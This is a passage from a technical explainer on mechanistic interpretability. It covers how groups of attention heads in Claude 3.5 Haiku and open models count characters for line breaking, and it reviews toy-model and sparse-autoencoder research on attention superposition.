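If one turn of the circle is long enough to avoid repeats, the score is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain ($k - i = \varepsilon$). The score depends only on the difference $k - i$, so the same head works for lines of 50 characters and lines of 120. A straight-line code could not do this, because the QK circuit would multiply the two numbers. A count of 40 in a 50-character line would give 40 × 50 = 2,000, while a count of 100 in a 110-character line would give 100 × 110 = 11,000, although ten characters remain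 in both.

One such head can detect that the end of the line is near, but it measures the distance poorly. The researchers call the heads in the group 0, 1 and 2. Head 0 gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. Confusing the two would be serious, since a ten-character word fits only when 17 remain.

The other two heads are in the same layer, and their weights shift the count relative to the width by different amounts, so each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. Their ranges overlap. Head 0's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, head 1's output when 10 to 20 remain, and head 2's output when 5 to 15 remain.

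In an invented example, one head attends to the newline with weight 0.5 both when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain, so its output alone can't distinguish the two cases. A second head has weights of 0.8 and 0.1 at these distances. If the heads write in perpendicular directions, their joint output is (0.5, 0.8) in the first case and (0.5, 0.1) in the second, which a later layer can easily tell apart.

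The measured outputs are close to this picture. Gurnee and colleagues projected them onto the two directions that captured 92% of the variation in the model's representation of the characters remaining. In that plane, each head's output moved back and forth along a roughly straight line. The sum of the three outputs traced a two-dimensional curve, with the counts of characters remaining evenly spaced along it.

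The model combines this estimate with the length of the next word much later in the network. About 90% of the way through, the directions for characters remaining and for the length of the next token are nearly perpendicular, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the token fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, 91% of the time such a boundary gave a higher score to a case that needed a line break than to one that didn't. The boundary heads' output is only one input to the decision to break the line, since it doesn't depend on the length of the next word.

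### Why a curve takes more than one head

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model needs several boundary heads because a single one cannot produce enough curvature. The reason is that a head only averages what it reads. Suppose a head divides its attention between the newline, with weight $a$, and some default token, with weight $1-a$, and that the two tokens would contribute the vectors $u$ and $w$ if they had all the attention. The head's output is

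$$a\,u + (1-a)\,w = w + a\,(u - w)$$

This vector stays on the straight line between $w$ and $u$, no matter how the weight $a$ depends on the distance to the end of the line of text. If a second head's output moves along a different straight line and at different distances, the sum of the two outputs follows a bent path.

The conclusion holds only under certain conditions. If a head spreads its attention over three tokens with different contributions, its output can leave the straight line. A head can also pass on a curve already present in the vectors it reads. MLPs can bend a representation too, and Gurnee and colleagues limit their argument to cases "in the absence of MLP contributions". The main support for the conclusion is the measurement that the individual heads' outputs were almost straight. The researchers also report that after finding the first boundary head, they correctly predicted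 that there had to be others.

The argument doesn't establish how many heads are needed or that they must be in one layer, since heads in different layers also add to the residual stream. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads in several layers. Two heads are enough to span a plane, so without one of the three, the other two might still produce a curve, though probably a less even one, with some distances squeezed together.

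### Counting with the last newline as a starting point

The boundary heads need a character count to work with, and heads in layer 0 produce the first version of it. In principle, a single head could count exactly. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy head that gives every token since the last newline the same small attention weight $\alpha$ and leaves the rest on the newline. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and each other token contributes a vector $v$ times its length in characters. If the tokens have lengths $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the output is

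$$\alpha\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n)\,v$$

This is the exact character count, scaled by $\alpha$. It works for up to $1/\alpha$ tokens, so a weight of 0.02 would be enough for 50. But every count lies along the single direction $v$, so this method has the same problems as a straight-line code. A single head can therefore count characters, though representing the count precisely might require several.

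The real heads in layer 0 also use the newline as a resting place for their attention, which researchers call an attention sink. A head $h$ attends only to the newline for the first $s_h$ tokens of a line, its sink size. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of $r_h$. Since the average token has about 4 characters, the head can turn this attention pattern into a rough count:

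- While it attends to the newline, it promotes a count of about $s_h \times 4$.
- Once none of its attention is on the newline, it promotes a count of about $(s_h + r_h) \times 4$.
- In between, it mixes the two. It also raises or lowers the result depending on whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

The researchers report that one of these heads, L0H1, attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. With $s = 4$ and $r = 6$, the rule gives 16 characters at first and 40 later. This agrees with their observation that the head promotes counts of 5 to 20 while it attends to the newline and about 40 afterwards. The table adds an invented second head with $s = 10$ and $r = 8$, and assumes that each head moves its attention off the newline at a steady rate.

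| Tokens since the newline | L0H1 | Second head | Count if every token has 4 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 40 | 12 |
| 7 | 28 | 40 | 28 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 14 | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| 18 | 40 | 72 | 72 |

L0H1 tracks the count from the fourth to the tenth token and then stays at 40, where the second head starts tracking it. A line of 150 characters has about 37 tokens, so tracking the count across the whole line would need more heads with larger sinks.

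Each head writes a vector that promotes some counts and suppresses others. The best estimate is the count that fits the sum of these vectors, rather than an average of the heads' numbers. At the third token, the second head wrongly pushes the estimate towards 40, but L0H1 counteracts this error by suppressing counts of 30 to 80.

The length correction matters when tokens are unusually short or long. Ten three-character tokens make a line of 30 characters and ten six-character tokens make one of 60, but the attention pattern alone would give an estimate of 40 for both. When L0H1 attends to tokens shorter than four characters, it promotes counts of 10 to 35 and suppresses those above 40. With tokens of five or more characters, it does the opposite. Most of these heads also attend more to longer tokens.

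As with the boundary heads, each layer-0 head writes along roughly one direction, and the sum of their outputs forms the curve. Gurnee and colleagues added the outputs of five important layer-0 heads and picked the count whose probe best matched the sum. This predicted the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Using 11 heads from layers 0 and 1 raised the $R^2$ to 0.97. The layer-1 heads work similarly, but their individual outputs are already curved. They can also read the estimate from layer 0, and they seem to sharpen it.

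The attention heads affected the representation of the count four times as much as the MLPs did, so the researchers left the MLPs out of their account. That is a reasonable simplification for describing the main mechanism, but the heads are not the only source of the count. The 0.93 is for all five heads together, so it doesn't show how well four of them would do, or whether a different set from the same layer would come close.

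The model seems to compute the width of a finished line in much the same way, by counting the characters between neighbouring newlines. It uses only some of the same heads, probably because the attention pattern has to differ slightly when the current token is itself a newline. How Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines remains unknown.

### What the interventions tested

All the evidence so far comes from the weights and from the model's ordinary activity. Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on both representations. They first edited the residual stream at one early layer, removing the directions that carry the character count. Prediction became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. The character-count directions could carry other information as well, but then one would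 expect removing them to do more damage to predictions of ordinary words.

Next they edited the count in the "aluminum" example. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation at a count of $c$, they replaced the activation $a$ by

$$a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

at the last token, and adjusted the token before it to match. They did this in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six main directions was enough to alter the model's decision about the line break. The same two experiments on the two directions for characters remaining gave similar results: removing them mainly harmed the prediction of newlines, and editing them made a line break more or less likely.

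These experiments show that the model uses both quantities. They provide less evidence about what the heads do, because removing a direction from the residual stream removes what every component has written along it, including the MLPs and any heads outside the proposed group. The edits also bypass the heads that normally compute the count, because they insert it directly.

The remaining experiment tests the heads more directly. Gurnee and colleagues looked at what else the heads important for counting do in ordinary text, and noticed that some of them attend to the string "@@", which separates sections in code diffs. They then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. The heads now attended to both "@@" and the earlier newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

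To check whether any odd string would have this effect, they tried inserting 180 different pairs of characters. Without an insertion, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this moderately and left the newline as the most likely token, but a few, mainly ones that occur in code, lowered it a great deal. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to disrupt the prediction more.

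The researchers chose "@@" because of how these heads behave, so this is good evidence that the heads' attention matters. It isn't conclusive, because a string from code might also change the model's expectations about the text in other ways. Inserting "@@" while holding the heads' attention at its original values would test which explanation is right. If the heads are responsible, the model should predict a line break again.

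The study doesn't report what happens when a single boundary head or counting head is ablated, so we know what each head contributes to the sum but not whether the model needs all of them. The division of labour suggests that ablating head 1, whose output changes most between 10 and 20 characters from the end of the line, would cause errors mainly at those distances. If it caused no errors, or caused them equally at all distances, the description of the group would need to change.

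### The search for the same structure in open models

Only Anthropic can examine the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so independent checks have to use other models. The researchers published tracings of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, doing the line-breaking task, but they analyzed the heads in detail only in Haiku.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the first part of the study on several families of open models. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested whether each model predicted a newline where one belonged. GPT-2 models did so 12% to 20% of the time. Pythia-410m reached 64%, although it is much smaller than the largest GPT-2 model, and the Gemma 2 models reached 71% to 78%. The difference may come from how much wrapped text was in the models' training data.

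The models that did well also represented the count clearly. T-Tech trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the count, and the best $R^2$ was 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 for Qwen3-8B and 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.36 for GPT-2. The average activations again formed smooth curves, and three directions captured at least 94% of the variation in Llama and in the Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models.

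However, the probes worked best at layers 3 to 18, whereas Haiku already has a good estimate in its first two layers. A probe can work best at a later layer than the one where the count first appears, so these models might still have counting heads in layer 0. T-Tech didn't analyse attention heads, and all its documents had the same line width. Its results confirm that other models represent the count on a curve, but don't show how they compute it or compare it with different line widths.

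In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for the same kind of geometry in other ordered quantities, such as bracket nesting depth, Python indentation and the size of numbers. For every head in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B, they compared the distances between the average activations before and after multiplication by the head's query weights. Their "twist" score is 0 if the pattern of distances stays the same and rises as the multiplication rearranges it.

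The scores varied with the task and the model. For bracket depth, no head scored above 0.13, probably because the brackets already give the model much of the information. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B but only 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's strongly twisting heads kept the indentation levels in order. For the size of numbers, Qwen's heads scored almost as high but scrambled the order, so a high score doesn't by itself indicate a useful computation.

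Even the indentation result is only loosely related to boundary heads. A boundary head aligns one quantity with another, while the twist score measures only the query side. Bassi and Tomar also found that Qwen's heads as a whole twisted more than Gemma's, so twisting wasn't limited to a few specialised heads. When they altered the main directions for a quantity, probes could no longer read it accurately, but they didn't test whether the models' predictions changed.

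The closest match to the boundary heads comes from a different task in a larger model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given length and last word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Two of the three researchers had also worked on the study of Haiku.

They first looked for where the model stores the target length. In each test, they patched activations from a prompt that asked for a short sentence into a prompt that asked for a longer one. If the model then predicted the final word early, the patched activations must have carried the length. Patching at the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, had this effect from about layer 4 to layer 18, and almost none afterwards. Later tokens must therefore read the length from that position by layer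 18.

Only three heads in layer 18 (L18H24, L18H28 and L18H30) moved a noticeable amount of information from that token to the sentence. L18H28 was most active fairly early in the sentence, L18H24 became active around the middle, and L18H30 peaked at the end. Their combined output grew steadily and was largest just before the target length. Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads.

The same heads also seem to count when the prompt doesn't mention a length. If a text contains several random strings of equal length, the model predicts that the next one will end at the same point. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at the closing marks with those from prompts with strings of 10 to 24. The model then predicted that the next string would end at roughly the shorter length. In the countdown heads, the keys at the closing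 marks formed a curve of target lengths, and the queries formed a matching curve of current positions. For L18H24 and L18H30, keys and queries matched best when the position was about equal to the target. For L18H28, earlier positions matched longer targets, which fits its early activity.

This is much the same geometry as in Haiku, with three heads in one layer that respond at different distances from a target. But Dunefsky and colleagues don't report whether the three outputs are nearly one-dimensional and add up to a curve, which was the main evidence for a division of labour in Haiku. They also don't report ablating the heads one at a time. They chose the heads by the size of their outputs, and a large output may not have a large effect on the prediction.

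They also searched ordinary text for other uses of the countdown, using the summed output of all the heads in layer 18 and selecting the examples by hand. They found activity near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, among other places. The examples suggest a general ability to track a remaining length, but they don't establish that the same three heads provide it every time.

Llama uses grouped-query attention, in which eight query heads share each set of keys and values, and all three countdown heads share the same set. They therefore compare their queries with identical keys, so the differences in where they respond must come from the queries. This suits a group that measures one target length at several distances, but it also means that the architecture explains part of the heads' resemblance.

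## Why would a layer spread one function over several heads?

The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku form a group because each head's output moves along a nearly straight line, while the model needs a curve. That explanation suits quantities that vary smoothly, such as the distance to the end of a line. For other functions, researchers have looked for reasons in toy models, which are tiny transformers trained on artificial tasks with rules the researchers chose. Some of these reasons have held up better than others.

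### Two rules that start with the same token

A skip-trigram is a rule that predicts token C when token A appeared earlier and the current token is B. The earlier phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" are two such rules, and a single head mixes up their outputs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) calls them OV-incoherent, because the right output depends on which token is attending, and the OV circuit doesn't receive that information.

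A layer could give each rule its own head, but it would soon run out of heads. Two heads can do the job more cheaply:

- Head 0 attends to the present token and promotes the word that would complete the phrase if "keep" had come earlier.
- Head 1 attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the present token and writes the exact opposite of head 0.

The table shows the changes in the logits, using invented numbers.

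| Present token | "keep" earlier? | A single head that attends to "keep" | Head 0 | Head 1 | Heads 0 and 1 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | yes | mind +4, bay +4 | mind +4 | nothing | mind +4 |
| in | no | nothing | mind +4 | mind −4 | nothing |
| at | yes | mind +4, bay +4 | bay +4 | nothing | bay +4 |
| at | no | nothing | bay +4 | bay −4 | nothing |

Together, the two heads complete the phrase only if "keep" is present. This works because a head's attention weights add up to one, so when head 1 attends fully to "keep", it has no attention left for the current token. A third rule, such as "keep … under wraps", doesn't require a third head. Head 0 promotes "wraps" when the current token is "under", and head 1 suppresses it unless "keep" is present. However, all the rules must start with the same token.

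A researcher who tested only complete phrases would miss head 1 and conclude that head 0 performs the function alone. When the text contains "keep", direct logit attribution assigns the prediction entirely to head 0, and setting head 1's output to zero changes nothing. Head 1 matters only in texts without "keep", where it stops the model from predicting "mind" after every "in".

### The 2023 toy model and its reinterpretation

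In experiments reported in May 2023, Anthropic's researchers trained one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers called this attention superposition, by analogy with earlier toy models that stored more features than they had neurons. They also warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading.

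Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported on a simpler two-head model that implemented the condition described above. Two heads were enough to learn a large number of these rules with zero loss. The researchers wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that superposition was the best description of their example, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space.

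The two heads do two things: one looks up the completion, and the other cancels it when the starting token is missing. The original case for superposition counted each of the twenty rules as a separate function, which would require several functions to share a head, but on this description there are only as many functions as heads. The zero loss also counts against superposition, because functions packed into too few heads would normally interfere with each other.

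Trained models don't divide the work as neatly as the table does. Anthropic found that each head takes a subset of the rules. For example, the heads could keep the table's roles for "in" and swap them for "at". Head 0 would then promote "mind" after "in" and suppress "bay" after "at", and head 1 would do the reverse. Studied alone, each head would look polysemantic, although the algorithm would be the same.

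The reinterpretation is based on the two-head model, so it doesn't rule out superposition in the larger models of May 2023, but those models are no longer a clear example of it.

### Separating the rules with gates

*Gated Attention Blocks*, a project from the summer 2023 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, describes a different way heads could share rules. Two heads each handle one rule alone and handle a third rule together. In this invented example, head 1 changes the logits of "mind", "bay" and "wraps" by +2, −2 and +1 when it attends to "keep", and head 2 changes them by −2, +2 and +1. When a head is not attending to "keep", it attends to a token from which it writes nothing. When both heads attend to "keep", their changes to "mind" and "bay" cancel, and the logit of "wraps" rises by 2.

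| Present token | Heads that attend to "keep" | mind | bay | wraps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | head 1 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| at | head 2 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| under | both | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The correct word always scores highest. At "under", the heads' contributions cancel out for "mind" and "bay" and add up for "wraps". However, "wraps" also gets a point at "in" and "at", where it doesn't belong. This is the kind of interference one would expect from superposition, and the conditional algorithm doesn't have it.

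The project trained a one-layer model with four heads on five OV-incoherent rules. A rule counted as belonging to a single head if the model still ranked the right completion first no matter which of the other heads were removed. By this test, four rules each belonged to a single head, and the fifth depended on all four heads.

The researchers then trained a modified attention layer with eight heads to reproduce the outputs of the original layer. Each head in the new layer has a gate for every pair of tokens, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's attention from one token to the other. The training penalises one fully open gate less than two half-open ones, which discourages several heads from linking the same two tokens. In the trained layer, each of the five rules belonged to a single head.

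The new layer had eight heads for five rules, so it had room to separate them regardless of the gates. The researchers didn't compare it systematically with an ordinary eight-head layer or with a gated layer trained without the penalty, so we don't know how much the gates contributed. They also didn't work out how the original model implemented the rules, and its heads didn't seem to give the shared starting token their full attention. The experiment shows that a wider layer can do the same task with one rule per head, but not that the original layer stored five separate functions.

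### When the answer depends on two earlier tokens

The penalty applies to heads that link the same two tokens, so it might miss another proposed form of superposition, in which the present token needs information from several earlier tokens. *Gated Attention Blocks* does not test this form. Such a case can be OV-coherent: the present token is always the same, but what a head should write after reading one earlier token depends on another.

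Suppose every text contains two of the letters A, B and C, and the model has to name the pair. Two heads can solve this if they rank the letters in opposite orders and each attends only to the letter present that is highest in its own ranking.

| Letters in the text | Head 1 (A, then B, then C) | Head 2 (C, then B, then A) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | reads A: AB +1, AC +1 | reads B: AB +1 | AB +2, AC +1 |
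| A and C | reads A: AB +1, AC +1 | reads C: AC +1, BC +1 | AC +2, AB +1, BC +1 |
| B and C | reads B: BC +1 | reads C: AC +1, BC +1 | BC +2, AC +1 |

Head 1 attends to A whenever the text contains it, so if the head attends to B, A must be absent and the head can promote only BC. A head can therefore use information about tokens it isn't attending to.

One head is enough for this task, although it appears to need two. The head can give each letter half its attention and promote both pairs that contain the letter by 2. For A and B, this adds 2 to AB and 1 to each of the other pairs, so AB, the right answer, scores highest. The same method works for the other pairs. The task is not an example of superposition, even though it has three rules and one head can implement them all. The head does need enough internal dimensions to tell the letters apart. If it has too few, a second head can help,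 but only because the first lacks width.

### Five functions in two heads

Building a task from a known number of functions avoids the problem of counting them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes such a task, built from five "true" heads, each with its own random OV matrix $W_k$. For each sample, the researchers drew a random residual stream $X$, with one row per token, and a random attention pattern $A_k$ for each head. The target was the sum of the five heads' outputs, with negative values set to zero.

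The model had to approximate this target with two heads. It learned a table of weights $M$ with two rows and five columns, and used the same table to blend the five attention patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two. If $m_k$ is column $k$ of the table, multiplying out the two heads gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} (m_k \cdot m_l)\, A_k X W_l^\top$$

before the model sets negative values to zero. Each $m_k$ is the head-loading vector of function $k$. The terms with $k = l$ reproduce the five true functions if every $m_k$ has length one. The others are interference: they apply the attention pattern of one function to the OV matrix of another.

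Two functions interfere unless their vectors are perpendicular. A plane can contain at most two mutually perpendicular vectors, so five functions must interfere. If five unit vectors were evenly spaced around a circle, for example, neighbours would be 72° apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and the other pairs would have a dot product of −0.81.

Anthropic reports that the learned vectors formed a geometric pattern similar to the arrangement of features in the earlier toy models of superposition. The pattern depended on the OV matrices being sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero. The researchers usually saw no signs of superposition with dense matrices. A plausible reason is that a sparse matrix changes only a few coordinates of the output, so functions rarely interfere with each other, whereas with dense matrices almost every interference term affects almost every coordinate.

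This is the clearest of the toy examples of attention superposition. The target contains five independent functions by construction, and they cannot be redescribed as two. However, the experiment gives the model the five attention patterns, so the model never has to produce them from queries and keys. The model can also combine the patterns with negative weights, whereas an ordinary head's attention weights are always positive. The experiment therefore shows how two heads could store five functions, but not whether ordinary heads could learn the attention patterns this would require.

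### How much one head can store

Another reason to use several heads is that each one has limited capacity. Adler (2025) studies this limit in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, for the part of attention that decides where to attend. In Adler's setup, a layer must store a list of relations between tokens, each specifying that one token should attend to another. The limited resource is the total key dimension $D_K$, the number of heads times the length of each head's key vectors.

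A counting argument gives the minimum budget. With residual stream vectors of length $d$, the query and key matrices have $2 d D_K$ entries. If each entry holds $b$ usable bits, the matrices can distinguish about $2^{2bdD_K}$ lists of relations. There are $\binom{m(m-1)}{r}$ possible lists of $r$ relations among $m$ tokens, so the layer can represent all of them only if

$$D_K \gtrsim \frac{1}{2bd}\log_2\binom{m(m-1)}{r}$$

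Apart from a logarithmic factor, the required budget grows in proportion to $r/d$. This scaling doesn't yet explain why a layer should have several heads, because a single wide head could use the whole budget.

The advantage of several heads comes from interference. When there are many more tokens than dimensions, the tokens' embeddings overlap, and a query meant for one token partly matches others. Adler analyses the case where each token has exactly one partner. In his construction, the score of the right partner grows in proportion to the head's key length $d_k$, while the main noise term grows as

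$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

where $B$ is the number of partners the head has to handle. For the signal to exceed the noise, $d_k$ must be at least proportional to $(B/d)^2 \log m$.

With 512 tokens and 64 dimensions, a single head has $B = 512$ and needs a key length of $8^2 = 64$ units, leaving out the constant and the factor $\log m$, which are the same in both cases. Eight heads with 64 partners each need one unit apiece, or 8 in total. Splitting the work among heads reduces the total key length to an eighth. This comparison holds within Adler's construction, and another single-head design might need fewer units. The heads' scores also have to compete, for example through a softmax in each head. If the layer just added the raw scores, the eight heads would be equivalent to one wide head.

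In experiments with 64 to 512 tokens and 16 to 64 dimensions, the smallest budget that worked was close to $1.19\, m \log m / d$. The best number of heads increased with $m/d$, and the heads were narrow, with a median key length of 11. Several heads still had an advantage when Adler trained a full one-layer transformer with GPT-2's token embeddings on 6,144 tokens. With larger budgets, some single-head models failed completely and the rest reached about 81% accuracy, while models with several heads came close to 100%. The task required attending to only one position at a time, so the extra heads weren't needed to look at several places at once. But splitting a total key dimension of 64 among eight heads could reduce accuracy.

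In Adler's construction, each relation is assigned to one head. Heads with the same general role, such as recalling associations, would each handle different tokens. This is a division of labour rather than attention superposition, and ablating one head should damage the associations that head handles. Adler also suggests that repeating valuable relations in several heads could reduce noise, but this would make the heads partly redundant.

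### Pairs of heads that share when heads run short

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how heads cooperate. The researchers trained one-layer attention models to do linear regression from 40 examples in each prompt. Each example had five input numbers and an answer, a weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. The weights changed from prompt to prompt, and the model had to predict the answer for a new input.

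After training, each head $h$ was almost fully described by two numbers. One, $\omega_h$, determines how strongly the head favours examples whose inputs resemble the new one, and the other, $\mu_h$, scales what it writes. If $s_\ell$ is the dot product of the inputs of example $\ell$ with the new input, and $y_\ell$ is that example's answer, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_h \mu_h \sum_{\ell} y_\ell\, \frac{\exp(\omega_h s_\ell)}{\sum_j \exp(\omega_h s_j)}$$

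The two-head model learned one positive head, with $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.5$, and one negative head with the opposite values. The positive head adds the answers of similar examples, and the negative head subtracts the answers of dissimilar ones.

To see why the pair works, note that for a small $\omega$ the exponential is almost a straight line. With $L$ examples, the output of the positive head is then approximately

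$$\mu\,\bar{y} + \frac{\mu\omega}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(s_\ell - \bar{s})$$

where $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{s}$ are averages over the examples. The first term is the average answer, which is no help in predicting how the answer depends on the input. The negative head produces the same expression with the sign of the first term reversed, so in the sum the average cancels and the useful second term doubles. The result is close to one step of gradient descent, a standard method for fitting a regression. A single head can't cancel the average in this way. The one-head model settled on a larger $\omega$ of about 0.52 and made larger errors.

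The positive and negative heads divide the work, since without the negative head the model would lose half of the useful term and add 3.5 times the average answer to its prediction. Using more than two heads brought no further improvement. In a model with four heads, one was positive, two shared the negative role and the fourth did almost nothing. The two negative heads had nearly the same $\omega$ and therefore similar attention patterns, so only the sum of their $\mu$ values mattered. One trained layer can therefore contain positive and negative heads that do different jobs, two similar heads that split one job arbitrarily, and a head with no function.

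He et al. then gave the model two regression tasks at once. Of the six inputs, the first task used the first four and the second task used the last four. With enough heads, the model learned separate attention patterns for the two tasks. When there were too few heads, individual heads served both. Sharing a head is a compromise because each head has only one attention pattern. If it compares examples on all six inputs, two of those inputs are irrelevant to each task.

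The researchers call this sharing superposition. The term fits this case better than it fits the skip-trigram model, because the tasks here differ in which inputs matter. The point at which sharing begins is less clear. They say it begins when there are more tasks than heads but fewer than twice as many, but if there are two tasks, no whole number of heads meets that condition. Since a single task works best with two heads, sharing might already begin when there are fewer than two heads per task.

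### What carries over to language models

These results show that training can produce several kinds of head group, and they suggest how to recognize each kind in a language model. A conditional pair should have one head that matters mainly when the condition is absent. A positive and a negative head should cancel a large part of each other's output. If heads divide a list of associations, ablating different heads should cause errors on different items. Under superposition, ablating one head should harm several unrelated functions.

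We can't infer from the toy models how often such groups occur in language models. Most of the toy models have a single layer, and the skip-trigram models also lack MLPs and use embeddings that keep all tokens perfectly separate. A language model could instead, for example, check for "keep" in one layer and use the result in the next. Researchers also choose the ratio of functions to heads in the toy models.

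Nobody knows the true number of functions in a language model, so researchers can't check whether it exceeds the number of heads. They can easily miscount even when they wrote all the rules themselves, as the skip-trigram model shows. Jermyn and colleagues built on the 2024 toy model to test an 18-layer language model, using features that combine attention patterns in the same way. Restricting each feature to one head made the results worse, but they described this as only "a moderate update" towards attention superposition.

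## How common are features that depend on several heads?

Researchers measure how often trained language models spread a function over several heads by dividing a layer's output into parts and checking how many heads each part depends on. Three projects have done this since 2024, but each defined the parts differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

### Examples from sparse autoencoders

Kissane and colleagues found an SAE feature that depends on several heads in GELU-2L, a two-layer research model. The feature, in layer 1 (the second layer), is active in questions that begin with "Which", and it raises the logit of the question mark. Using direct feature attribution over 10 million tokens, they found that three heads each explained more than 10% of the variance in the feature's value. The heads mostly copied information from the word "Which". This word accounted for over half of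 the variance, and for over 95% when the feature was strongly active.

These credits don't show whether the three heads are redundant or divide the labour, for example by handling questions of different lengths.

Other features in the same layer depend almost entirely on one head. For example, the induction head L1H6 explained 94% of the variance of a feature that predicts "board" when the current token came before "board" earlier in the text. Kissane and colleagues found 586 other features in which L1H6 had a share of at least 60%, judging by the SAE's weights. Of these, 450 behaved like induction features for a particular token, compared with 3 of 500 features in which its share was below 10%. These examples don't establish how common single-head and multi-head features are in the layer.

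The study's best-known figure is about heads rather than features. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the researchers inspected the ten features in which that head had the largest share. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. In another 8 heads, only one or two features didn't fit. Counting those heads as having a single function lowers the estimate to 85%. The estimate also depends on how broadly we define a function. All ten features of L5H10 seemed to track what the text was about, but the researchers classified the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated.

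They also checked one head, L10H2, without using an SAE. Its features had suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and also completes web addresses. On test prompts for each task, ablating L10H2 increased the model's error more than ablating any other head in the layer.

The 90% figure is consistent with attention superposition, which requires polysemantic heads. But we can't use it to estimate how many features span heads, because a head can have several functions without sharing any of them. In a layer with 12 heads and 1,200 features, for example, each head could produce 100 features alone. Every head would then be polysemantic, but no feature would depend on more than one head. The inspection also selected features in which one head had an especially large share, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses behaviour that relies on several heads.

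The features also showed a difference between two induction heads in GPT-2 small, L5H1 and L5H5, that had seemed redundant. Many of L5H1's top features were active only when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text. The researchers tested this on repeated strings of random tokens by measuring each head's attention to the token that induction would predict next. L5H1's attention was below 0.3 when one token matched and rose above 0.7 for longer matches, while L5H5's was already about 0.7 when one token matched.

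The researchers then took real texts with longer matches and changed a token so that only one token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. L5H1 therefore depends more on the longer match than L5H5 does, even though the two heads have the same label and sit in the same layer.

### Features that combine attention patterns

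In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues described a method intended for features that use several heads, the multitoken transcoder. Instead of rebuilding a layer's output, as an SAE does, it predicts the output from the layer's input, in three steps:

1. At every token $j$, an encoder computes the strength $e_f(x_j)$ of each feature $f$.
2. An attention pattern specific to the feature moves these strengths to later tokens.
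3. At the token where a strength arrives, a decoder writes the feature's direction $d_f$ in proportion to it.

The attention pattern in the second step is a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's own heads:

$$A^{(f)} = \lambda_{f,0}\, I + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \lambda_{f,h}\, A^{(h)}$$

The weights $\lambda_{f,h}$ make up the feature's head-loading vector. They can be negative, and they stay the same for every text. The identity matrix $I$ leaves a feature at its own token, which allows for computation that moves nothing. Apart from constant terms, the predicted output at position $i$ is then

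$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} A^{(f)}_{ij}\, e_f(x_j)$$

For example, if a feature's weights on two heads are 0.6 and 0.4, and those heads attend to a token with weights of 0.5 and 0.9, the feature's attention to that token is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.66.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer language model. The training penalised prediction errors, and it also penalised feature strengths to keep the number of active features low. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to items that break a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to negate, and its output changed sign after the negation.

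The researchers tested whether features need several heads by training a second version that kept only one head for each feature. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same prediction error.

### Does the better fit show how the model works?

The multi-head version was almost bound to fit at least as well, because every single-head feature is also a permitted multi-head feature with the weights on the other heads set to zero. It could fit worse only if training worked less well. An improvement alone is therefore not evidence for attention superposition, but the size of the improvement might be.

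A feature that uses $m$ heads can be replaced exactly by $m$ single-head features, one for each head, with the same encoder and decoder directions. If the single-head version really needs two to four times as many active features, the active multi-head features must use at least two to four heads on average. This assumes that training finds good solutions and that the single-head dictionary has room for all the copies. If it runs out of room, it will perform worse for reasons unrelated to how the model uses its heads.

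A feature that uses several heads may still have more than one function. Suppose one head copies "is a digit" from the previous token, and another copies it from the start of the line for an unrelated purpose. If both heads write in the same direction, the transcoder can represent both behaviours with one feature instead of two, using weights (1, 1), and predict just as accurately.

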